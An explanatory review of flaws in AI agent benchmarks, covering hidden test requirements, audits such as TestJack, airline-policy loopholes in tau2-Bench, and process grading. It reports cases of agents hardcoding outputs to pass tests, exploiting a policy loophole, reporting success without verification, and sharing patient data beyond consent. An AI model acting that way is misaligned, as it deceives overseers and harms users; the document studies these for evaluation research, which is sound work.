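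TestJack's reviewer, a language model, accepts a test of unstated behaviour only if that behaviour is a "necessary and ordinary consequence" of the request, given the software's publicly promised behaviour. It rejects tests of exact error messages, ordering or formatting unless the request or that promised behaviour specifies them. This works well for code, where one promised behaviour often entails another, but less well for the deletion task. Deleting the only copy of a contract is compatible with "Delete old documents", so a strict reader might conclude that the backup check isn't a necessary consequence.

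A scale can be more informative than a yes-or-no judgment because it can separate what an agent can look up from what it has to know already. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) scores each detail 0 if the request states it, 1 if an agent can find it in the project's files, 2 if convention constrains it and 3 if the reference solution's author chose it freely. When a language model applied this scale to details from SWE-bench Pro, the names of functions and other parts of the code averaged 1.88, and the inputs that functions take averaged 2.45. Many such details seem neither obvious nor wholly arbitrary, and someone still has to decide how strongly convention must constrain a detail before an agent can be expected to get it right.

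Yao and colleagues try to replace that judgement with a count. For a requirement *q* that the request doesn't state, they look at the models whose runs passed the official tests. A model "skips" *q* if most of its passing runs fail a test of *q*. They then calculate

ρ(*q*) = (number of models that skip *q*) / (number of models with passing runs)

If ρ(*q*) is at most one half, they class the requirement as implied, because most models met it without being told. If ρ(*q*) is above one half, they class it as ambiguous, and their rule is that no run should fail for missing it. Stated requirements always count, however many models skip them. Counting models rather than runs prevents a single model with hundreds of runs from determining how a requirement is classed.

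Suppose six models attempt the deletion and two of them usually skip the backup check. Then ρ is one third, the check is implied, and runs that skip it fail. If four models usually skip it, ρ is two thirds and the same runs are excused, even though the user, the request and the disk are unchanged. The second case is plausible, since every model that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested failed more than half of their scenarios.

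Yao and colleagues admit that their ambiguous class can contain requirements that are clear but widely skipped. Models may skip a clear requirement because their training rewarded passing tests that didn't cover it, because instructions in the software around them often call for as few changes as possible, or because they share the same misreading. The count measures what current models do, so it is only indirect evidence of what a competent reader could infer. It is probably most useful as a warning that someone should reread the request.

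### A third of passing runs refuted

TestJack refutes a passing run by finding what Yao and colleagues call a witness test. The test must check something that the request requires, and the reference solution must pass it while the run fails it. Both the request and the reference solution are needed, because tests written from the request alone could contain a mistaken expectation, and tests written by comparing the run with the reference solution could punish incidental differences. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study, PatchDiff, in which reviewers examined patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. The reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of these patches as incorrect, and couldn't judge most of the others either way.

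To begin the audit, a language-model agent makes three copies of the project: one with the run's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The agent breaks the request into requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then looks for code that the tests never execute, answers written to match the tests, and ordinary bugs. For each fault it suspects, it writes a test and runs it on the copies. The reviewer then decides whether each test checks something the request requires, without using the reference solution to infer requirements. If the run's patch fails even one valid test, the run is judged incorrect.

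Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 runs by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on five coding benchmarks. Of these, 4,487 passed the official tests. TestJack refuted 1,545 of the passing runs, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
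| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The overall figure depends largely on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted runs. Across the other four benchmarks combined, TestJack refuted 18.6% of passing runs. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. The mix of models also varies by benchmark, and all the runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank the benchmarks' tests.

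DeepSWE's high rate is still surprising, because engineers wrote its tests by hand to accept any correct implementation. But tests that accept every correct solution may also accept incorrect ones. An auditor can also find more untested requirements when the request is detailed.

Some refuted runs missed requirements that were plainly stated in the request. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files. The request specified a new database column for the files' locations. The agent's code referred to the column but never created it, so the server couldn't store the locations. The run passed because the only graded test checked that scanning a folder found a file called "cover.jpg".

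In another task, from the book catalogue Open Library, the program had to report how many notes it could not move because of conflicts. The agent's code always reported one failure, regardless of the actual number, and the official test contained only one conflict. Yao and colleagues present this as reward hacking, meaning that the code satisfies the test instead of the task. They add that the example in the request includes the phrase "one failure", and they make no claim about the model's intent.

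Other runs failed to meet implied requirements. The cookie task required standard matching of web domains but didn't mention dots at the end of a domain name. One agent's code removed these dots, so it accepted a cookie that the standard rules reject. A competent web developer could have looked up the rules, even if few would have remembered this one.

Each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which is better evidence than a model's opinion of the code. The test proves that the run behaves differently from the reference solution, but a language model still judges whether the request requires the reference solution's behaviour. TestJack also audits only passing runs. Some of the 4,375 failing runs may be false fails, especially on SWE-bench Pro, where the tests are overly strict, so 33.2% is not an estimate of the true success rate.

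### Why the cheaper audit disagrees

Auditing every run separately is expensive, so Yao and colleagues built a cheaper variant. It first writes extra tests for each task, then audits up to three randomly chosen passing runs and applies every witness test it finds to all the other runs. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this cost $4,037, 84.6% less than the full audit, and caught 72.4% of the runs the full audit had refuted.

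The cheaper variant also refuted many runs that the full audit had let stand. It refuted 1,863 runs on these benchmarks, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of its refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests. The full audit applies each finding only to the run it came from, whereas the cheaper variant applies it to every run. If a test depends on one reading of an unclear request, it fails every agent that chose another reading.

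One example is a task to stop a scrolling log from jumping to the newest entry while the user is reading an older one. The request called for a flag named `is_following_end` but didn't define it. The flag could mean only that the user is looking at the end of the log, or it could also require automatic scrolling to be on. These meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, a case the request doesn't mention. The reference solution used the narrower meaning, but all 30 audited runs used the broader one and failed the new test.

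Another task involved a monitor that declares a website recovered after a set number of successful checks. The request didn't specify whether to reset the count of successes before or after reporting the recovery. With the number set to two, the reference solution reported a count of 0 and all seven audited runs reported 2. Both answers are consistent with the request. Yao and colleagues point out that an extra sentence and an example would have resolved the ambiguity in either task.

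Under their majority rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have underspecified requests, as do 3 of the 13 SkillsBench tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks. Underspecification probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. The cheaper variant refuted roughly 920 DeepSWE runs that the full audit did not, but DeepSWE has about 25 passing runs per task, so the 29 underspecified tasks would have only about 730 between them unless they had unusually many.

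The full audit may have missed some real faults, since it makes at most three attempts to find and confirm them in each run. In that case, 49.2% understates the cheaper variant's accuracy, and 34.4% understates the share of passing runs that break a requirement. The 34.4% could instead be too high if the reviewer accepted tests of behaviour that the requests left open.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival method, which strengthens a benchmark's tests before looking at any agent's work. It reports that one in five patches counted as solved from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified is wrong. Yao and colleagues object that this method takes its expectations from the reference solution and so can penalise choices that the request leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. When they ran it on the same three benchmarks as their own cheaper variant, it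 refuted only 248 runs, and the full audit agreed with 50.4% of those refutations. The audit agreed no more often with the cheaper variant's refutations, even though that variant takes its requirements from the request.

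## Graders that demand what the request never said

An agent can write a working fix and still fail a coding benchmark because the tests check for something nobody asked it to do. Benchmark builders rarely write such tests on purpose. They mostly reuse tests that developers wrote for a different reason.

### From a discussion to a hidden test

Suppose someone reports a bug in an open-source program. A contributor sends in a fix, and a maintainer (one of the people who decide what goes into the program) asks for the new code to be in a separate function, so the contributor creates one and names it. They also agree to fix a related bug at the same time. Neither updates the bug report, since both know what they agreed.

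The contributor then writes tests for the finished change. The tests call the new function by name and also cover the related bug. They suit the project because they only need to check that this particular code works and keeps working. Nobody will submit another version of a fix the project has already accepted, so the tests don't need to allow for one.

Later, a benchmark's builders use the bug report as the request and the tests as the grader. The agent has to match decisions from a discussion it never saw. OpenAI says this history is why the descriptions, code and tests in SWE-bench Pro don't always fit together.

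One such test concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user reported that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see something like "a : String" in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, and the tests begin by importing it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

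### Eighty-two faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified

The Pyreverse case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of such flaws. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

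Its researchers picked the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 problems (59.4% of the 138). In 49 (35.5%), as with Pyreverse, the tests enforced details of the code that the report didn't specify. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked features that the report didn't mention. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

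In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover more than the request asks for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers whose *n*-th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed 0 when 0 was a correct answer. The developers fixed this together with two other reported problems and wrote tests for all three, but the benchmark's request includes only the report about the missing 0. OpenAI says that models often fixed the bug they were told about, then failed the tests for the other two.

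The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of those 500. Expert review still did poorly, since all 82 had passed a check by three experts in 2024.

Unfair tests lower scores less for a model that saw the developers' fix during training, because it already knows what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A pass on such a task may reflect the model's training data more than its skill at repairing software.

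OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

### The replacement has the same fault

OpenAI withdrew that suggestion in July 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the requests, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

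In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own views from the request, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

OpenAI lists two other faults besides overly strict tests and underspecified requests. Misleading requests point towards behaviour that the tests reject, and tests with low coverage check too little. Low coverage causes false passes, which TestJack's audit looked for, while the other three faults mostly cause false fails.

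To decide whether a request was underspecified, the investigating agents needed to know what a developer could have learned from the project. The agents could open its files, run its tests and see where earlier attempts had gone wrong. Suppose a request doesn't say what a function should do with invalid input, but every similar function in the same file raises the same error. A developer who read the file would make this function raise that error too, so the request is ambiguous only to someone who hasn't read the file. But an agent couldn't have found the name `get_annotation` in the old code, because the fix introduced that function.

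The engineers judged more tasks broken than the agent-assisted review did. The last row of the table below is the first row minus the second, assuming each task is counted once, under its main fault.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks, out of 731 | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault is that the tests check too little | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Main fault is something else | about 170 | about 180 |

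The two reviews differ mostly on tests that check too little. Their counts of tasks with faults that can fail a correct solution are close, at about 170 and 180.

OpenAI observes that the engineers more often gave a task several labels, and concludes that the agents found the same broad problems but missed some that overlapped. The gap in the second row may have a simpler explanation. The automated process relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that checks too little produces no failure to investigate. An engineer comparing the request with the tests can notice that a check is missing. The engineers may also have been primed to find faults, because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of these tasks.

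OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but it also cast doubt on its own scores by reporting that weak tests were passing incomplete work and that its own model had memorised answers. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting old bug reports.

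### When one person's reading becomes the answer

Hidden requirements can also arise when someone writes a benchmark task from scratch. In τ²-Bench's airline tasks, an annotator reads the airline's policy and records the actions an agent should take for a particular customer. The grader then compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one those actions would produce. If the policy can be read in two ways, the annotator has to pick one to finish writing the task, perhaps without realising there was a choice. The agent gets the policy but isn't told which reading the annotator picked.

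*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies places where the policy supports more than one reading. One is a clause about compensation for delayed flights. If a customer complains and "wants to change or cancel the reservation", the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Read strictly, this means the customer must change or cancel the reservation to get the certificate. But the annotator of Task 27 expected the agent to issue a $150 certificate without changing or cancelling any flights.

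In one run, GPT-5 took the strict view, changing the customer's flights and then issuing a $150 certificate. The grader recorded both expected actions, but the run scored zero because the flight change had altered the database. None of the 12 runs by three models passed this task, although several ended in tool errors unrelated to the policy. Anthropic advises engineers that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. In March 2026 the benchmark's maintainers removed the certificate from the expected actions, so they evidently came to disagree with the annotator.

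Cao found that ambiguities like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% on the rest. For Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, the differences were only about five percentage points. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were just harder, the strongest model should have had the smallest drop. This evidence is suggestive, but seven tasks is a small sample, and Cao confirmed an ambiguity's effect only on tasks that at least one run had failed, which would tend to lower the average pass rate on those seven.

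Cao also audited the benchmark's retail tasks. The retail policy has unclear clauses too, but they affected no scores, because the shop's software blocks the actions that readers might disagree about. For instance, once an agent has modified an order, the order is no longer "pending" and the tools reject further changes. The airline's tools leave more to the agent. According to the airline's policy, they don't check whether a customer is entitled to cancel or receive compensation. Cao suggests that an unclear policy leads to unreliable scores when the tools also let agents act on different readings of it. With only two domains to compare, he can't separate the effect of permissive tools from that of a complicated policy.

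### A loophole that was also the right answer

The best-known dispute over these tasks is about the loophole that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found. Under the airline's policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights, but all reservations, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights". Opus 4.5 worked out from these two rules that it could upgrade a customer to economy and then change the flights, since the ticket would no longer be basic economy. The benchmark expected the agent to refuse the change, so the run failed.

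Anthropic's product announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it counted as a failure because it was unanticipated. It concedes that finding a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other settings. The less complimentary system card, a longer technical report on the model, describes the upgrade as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and distinguishes following the letter of an instruction from following its spirit. The model also found a second loophole, cancelling the booking and making a new one with the dates the customer wanted.

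Anthropic's testers then reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. Under the earlier rule against direct changes, the model had either not inferred this broader restriction or had inferred it and helped the customer anyway.

The benchmark includes the upgrade in other tasks, though it may have been unanticipated in the one Anthropic describes. In Task 32, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a nonstop flight, and Cao reports that the expected actions are to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants a different date, and the expected response is to refuse. Both tasks use the same policy, but an agent that always allows the upgrade route will fail Task 45, and one that never allows it will fail Task 32. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which argued in Task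 32 that the restriction still applies after an upgrade, failed all four runs of that task and passed three of four on Task 45.

Even agents that accepted the upgrade route could fail Task 32. In one run each, the three models changed the cabin and the flights in a single call instead of two. The customer would have ended up in the same cabin on the same flights, but all three runs scored zero.

Anthropic made its own corrected version of the airline tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.1% to 87.8% and that of its smaller model, Sonnet 4.5, from 70% to 77.4%. The two models had scored almost the same on the original tasks but were ten points apart on the corrected ones. The corrections covered other faults besides the loopholes, so the scores don't show how much of the rise came from accepting upgrades. Anthropic's own models benefited from the corrections, but people outside the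 company have also found many faults in these tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned version of the original benchmark hosted at Princeton, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The curators dropped the rest for problems such as wrong answers, answers that contradict the policy and unclear descriptions.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since included fixes from several outside groups, including Anthropic. According to Cao, the March 2026 release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven he had identified, but left the policy unchanged. In Task 32, the customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change. In Task 45, the customer now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances.

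Cao objects that the maintainers have given opposite answers to one question. That seems too harsh, because an agent can't use the upgrade route if the customer refuses to upgrade, whatever the policy allows. Cao proposes that the agent shouldn't suggest an upgrade as a way round the restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and that rule would justify both answers. His better point is that the policy still contains the unclear clause. Whoever writes the next task about a basic economy ticket will have to decide again what it means, and so will the agent.

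### Six decimal places nobody asked for

A hidden requirement can concern just a few digits of an answer. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run and answers questions about the results. Many of the answers are numbers that can differ slightly between runs of the same code, so the grader has to allow some variation.

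To decide how much, the benchmark's builders ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should fall 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula is

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. This is about five standard deviations either side of the mean, which is generous when the results vary. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects any answer that differs by even a tiny fraction. In Anthropic's example, the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. No question had asked for that much precision. It became a requirement because the builders' three runs happened to agree.

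*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025), a post from the Princeton team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, describes how the grading errors came to light. After Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team about the errors, it checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight tasks. Some had been marked wrong over tiny numerical differences, and others had unclear questions that the agent had interpreted in a valid but unexpected way. The team also removed one task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%.

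The percentages fit 35 correct answers out of 45 before the changes and 42 out of 44 after them, so only seven verdicts changed from fail to pass. The agent had presumably already passed one of the eight tasks.

Anthropic's guide for engineers attributes the rise from 42% to 95% to fixing the benchmark and using less restrictive software around the model. According to Kapoor, replacing the team's own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78% under the old grading. The regrading added the last 17 points, about a third of the total rise.

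The regraded score isn't directly comparable with other models' scores. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code is the only entry on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5 with the same software scored 62.2%, and some of its failures may have been grading errors too. Rechecking only the failed answers also can't lower a score, because any wrong answers that passed by mistake still count as correct.

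Kapoor says nobody noticed the errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. An agent that can't get the code to run never reaches the point where rounding matters. As agents improve, they fail fewer tasks for lack of ability, so the grader may cause a larger share of the remaining failures. This would also help explain why OpenAI found so many faults in the problems that o3 couldn't reliably solve.

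A grader can even contradict the request. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Agents could therefore fail by following the instructions, and did better if they ignored the target and kept improving their results.

### Is working out the conventions part of the job?

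Some unstated requirements are fair. Teams expect developers to learn how a project names things, reports errors and organises its files, and a developer who fixes a bug but ignores these conventions makes work for everyone else. If the request spelled out every convention, the benchmark would no longer test whether agents can find them. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built around this view. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for it from projects they maintain and defined what would make a change to those projects acceptable.

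There is also some evidence that agents can guess more of the unstated requirements than the audits suggest. The agent-assisted review of SWE-bench Pro flagged roughly 170 tasks for faults other than weak tests. If none of those tasks could be passed, no model could score above about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%, so at least 26 of them were passable. Memorisation could explain some of those passes, although OpenAI's earlier checks had found much less of it on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified.

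OpenAI's review addresses part of this defence, because the investigating agents searched the project before calling a request underspecified. Tests that enforce a convention the existing code makes plain, like the retrieval project's rule about putting passages into a template, should count as fair. But conventions don't cover everything the tests enforced. Python function names are normally written in lower case with underscores, but many names besides `get_annotation` fit that style. A developer asked to fix one bug in `nthroot_mod` also couldn't learn from any convention that they must fix two more.

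The defence is stronger for the airline. An employee who read that basic economy flights can't be modified would probably guess that the airline wants people to pay more for flexible tickets. It is less clear whether an upgrade is then a cheat or what the airline hoped for, since the customer pays the difference. An experienced employee would know how the company handles such cases or could ask a supervisor. The agent has only the policy, and the benchmark's answers to Tasks 32 and 45 support opposite conclusions.

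In many of SWE-bench Pro's faulty tasks, the hidden requirement falls between an obvious convention and an arbitrary name, so the audit depends on what the reviewing engineers considered reasonable to infer. Seeing the reference solution may have made them too lenient about hidden requirements. They may also have been too harsh, if they spent less time reading the surrounding code than someone who had to write the fix. A more direct check would be to give several developers the bug report and the old code, without the tests, and see how many meet the requirement.

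## When the way a task is done is part of doing it correctly

The unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro and τ²-Bench mostly checked the finished work, such as a function's name or the exact contents of a database. A grader can also require a step along the way, and the finished work may not show whether the agent skipped it. An evaluator has to know what the step was for to decide whether skipping it was an error.

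### Four roles a step can have

Some steps are part of the result. A patient who asks an agent to arrange a new walker is also entitled to decide who sees her medical records. If the agent sends them to a supplier without asking her, she gets the walker but loses that choice. Asking her afterward can't restore it, because the records have already been sent.

Other steps protect against harm. When an agent deletes documents to free disk space, checking for backups doesn't free any space, but it can keep the agent from deleting a document that has no copy. If every document has a copy, the user loses nothing when the agent skips the check.

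A step can also give someone reason to trust the result. A correct bug fix is still correct if nobody tests it, but the developer who receives it has less reason to believe it works. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled two duplicate flight bookings and told the customer it had succeeded, without looking the bookings up again. Both cancellations had gone through, but a tool call can fail without an error message, and the agent would probably have reported success in that case too.

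The remaining steps are habits, such as the administrator deleting the largest file first or someone clicking through a form in a particular order.

One way to identify a step's role is to imagine that the agent skipped it and everything went well, then ask what is still missing.

| Role | Example | What is still missing | Is skipping it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the result | Getting consent before sharing records | Something the requester was owed | Yes |
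| Protection against harm | Checking for backups | Nothing, this time | Yes, if the possible loss is serious and the agent had no other reason to think it was safe |
| Grounds for trust | Running the tests | A reason to believe the result | Yes, if the agent vouches for the result or someone will rely on it unchecked |
| Habit | The order of clicks | Nothing | No |

The two conditional answers allow other ways of working. An agent that moves the old documents to a second drive before deleting them has protected the user without checking any backup. An agent that delivers a fix and says it couldn't run the tests has left work undone, but it hasn't misled anyone.

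The same action can serve different purposes in different settings. Running the tests before handing code to a reviewer gives the reviewer reason to trust it. Running them before installing the code on a hospital's live system also protects patients. A written rule can also turn a habit into a requirement. For example, the airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. An agent that does so has disobeyed an instruction, even though this doesn't harm the customer's booking.

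### Two agents, one disk

Suppose two agents delete the same twenty old documents. One first checks the backup service and finds a copy of every document. The other deletes them without checking. The two disks are now identical, and neither user has lost anything.

The case for passing both agents is that the user wanted more space without losing anything irreplaceable, and both agents achieved that. The check was only a means of preventing a loss, and there was no loss to prevent. The second agent also finished sooner. This argument is useful because an evaluator who can't name the harm a step prevents may be enforcing a habit.

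The objection to the second agent is that it would have deleted the folder even if the copies had been missing. Suppose users make 100 such requests, and in five of them the folder holds documents with no other copy. The agent that checks can leave those documents alone or ask about them, so it destroys nothing irreplaceable. The agent that doesn't check does equally well on the other 95 requests but destroys the only copy in those five. An evaluator who compares the disks after one of the 95 can't tell the agents apart. Even a test of ten deletions, each with a 5% chance of involving an uncopied document, would miss the difference about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

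Whether a check is required still depends on what could be lost. If a check takes one minute, the careful agent spends 100 minutes preventing five losses, or 20 minutes for each. Spending 20 minutes is worthwhile to save a signed contract, but not to save thumbnail images that the computer can rebuild in seconds.

An evaluator should judge the second agent only by the cases that would have looked the same to it before it deleted anything. All 100 requests count, even though this disk was one of the 95, because the agent didn't know that. If the user had written "everything in here is backed up", nearly all such cases would have been safe, and the agent could reasonably have skipped the check. Under the same limit, an evaluator can't condemn an agent over unlikely disasters that it had no reason to expect.

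The argument from many cases is better for judging the agent, even though the other argument is right about what happened to this user. It also helps the evaluator decide whether the check was part of the intended task, which the end state doesn't show. The evaluator can ask the user, before anyone knows how the deletion will turn out, whether the agent may delete the documents without looking for copies. If the user says no, the check was one of their limits on how to reach the goal, and an agent that skipped it didn't do the whole task, even if the deletion did no harm.

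Putting some uncopied documents in the folder would expose the second agent. Evaluators can stage other dangers in the same way, for example by making a cancellation fail silently to see whether the agent notices. Staging helps less with consent. A test with a patient who would refuse can expose an agent that never asks, but sharing a willing patient's records without asking is also wrong, and the end state doesn't show it.

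### Comparing end states

Anthropic prefers grading results to grading the steps an agent took, because agents find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. That is a good reason not to grade steps that are only habits, but a weaker reason to ignore consent, since an approach that avoids asking the patient isn't valid. Anthropic's preference isn't absolute, and its sample grader for a coding task requires a call that runs the tests.

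Comparing end states can also pass an agent that did nothing. τ-bench deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The agent should look up the booking, recognise the problem and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that doing nothing also leaves it unchanged. They tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o.

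Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three items on comparing end states. The grader should accept every state that a successful agent could reach. It should check both what the agent should have changed and what it had no reason to touch, so that it detects damage elsewhere. The correct state should also be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it. An unchanged database falls far short of this last requirement, because an agent that does nothing also produces it. To tell a reasoned refusal from silence, the grader has to check what the agent looked up or said.

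A grader that followed all three items would still give the two agents with identical disks the same verdict.

### Matching a reference sequence

The most direct way to grade steps is to record one good run and compare other runs with it. A grader that used the administrator's run would notice that the second agent never queried the backup service. It would also mark down an agent that deleted the smallest file first, because the recording doesn't show which steps were precautions and which were habits.

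Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *AgentLens* by merging at least five passing runs of the same coding task into a branching diagram. Runs that begin alike share a path until their strategies differ, and each complete path is one known way to succeed. The software treats equivalent actions as the same, such as two different commands that search for the same text. It also takes timing into account, so reading a test file counts as exploration before the agent has edited anything but can count as verification afterwards.

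Sahoo and colleagues applied the method to 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,136 runs that passed, they classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had retried blindly, broken things it had already fixed, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, and some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by process quality instead of pass rate.

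A lucky pass isn't necessarily an error. Blind retries waste time but are harmless on a disposable copy of a project, whereas skipped verification leaves the developer with no reason to trust the result. The quality score doesn't distinguish between the two. Merging several runs also doesn't guarantee that the diagram contains the right steps. If all five passing runs skipped a precaution, the diagram omits it, and an agent that takes the precaution could appear to have departed from the expected steps.

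### Checkpoints

Checkpoints are intermediate results that any sensible route should pass through. *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, divides its tasks into checkpoints, according to a survey of grading methods in *ClawTrack* (2026). For the deletion task, an evaluator might give one point for listing the documents that have copies, one for freeing the space and one for telling the user what was deleted.

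This allows partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. But a point total can hide a serious omission. An agent that deletes everything without looking and then reports it honestly would get two points out of three, the same as an agent that makes the list and frees the space but forgets the report. Checkpoints also don't test the order of steps unless the evaluator adds that requirement, so an agent could get full marks even if it listed the copies after deleting them.

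### Ordering rules

A rule of the form "never B before A" fixes the order of two actions without restricting the agent's other steps. It suits steps that are useful only if they come first, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing their account.

Sharma and colleagues' system, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract such rules from an agent's written instructions, along with rules about tone, format and permitted tool inputs. It then makes further language model calls to check transcripts against these rules. The system found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received full marks on τ²-Bench.

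Many of the violations behind that 83% figure were trivial. Across all of Claude's runs, successful or not, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text with a tool call. In another 11, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. The answer was correct in the example given ($248 + $259 = $507).

OpenAI's o4-mini never combined text with a tool call, and it scored 80.6 out of 100 for following ordering and workflow rules, while Claude scored 59.2. A company choosing an agent by this score would have picked o4-mini, even though it changed customers' accounts seven times without the required identity check, which was the most important step. The other two models tested never did this.

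An ordering rule can also pass an agent that asked permission first, but for a different action. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) describes a patient who wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 got his permission to contact his primary care office. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent. A simple rule requiring consent before sharing information would pass this, but the consent didn't cover the clinic. The paper's grader caught the error because it checks each action against the permissions the agent holds at that moment.

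Code is better than a language model at checks like these when someone can state the rule exactly. In an experiment in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model read complete transcripts and the source code of the rule-based grader, but missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had caught. Its responses sometimes included excuses for the agent's behaviour. When it was also given the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

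But a check written in code can pass an agent that leaves evidence of an action without performing it. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if a command to make the database pause appeared in the database's log. According to Zhu and colleagues, agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran, which inflated results by 32.5%.

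### Gates that void a success

An evaluator who finds a broken rule must decide how much it should count against the agent. One option is to deduct marks, which lets a good result compensate for a missing step. Another is to use a gate, which fails an otherwise successful attempt if the agent broke any rule the gate covers.

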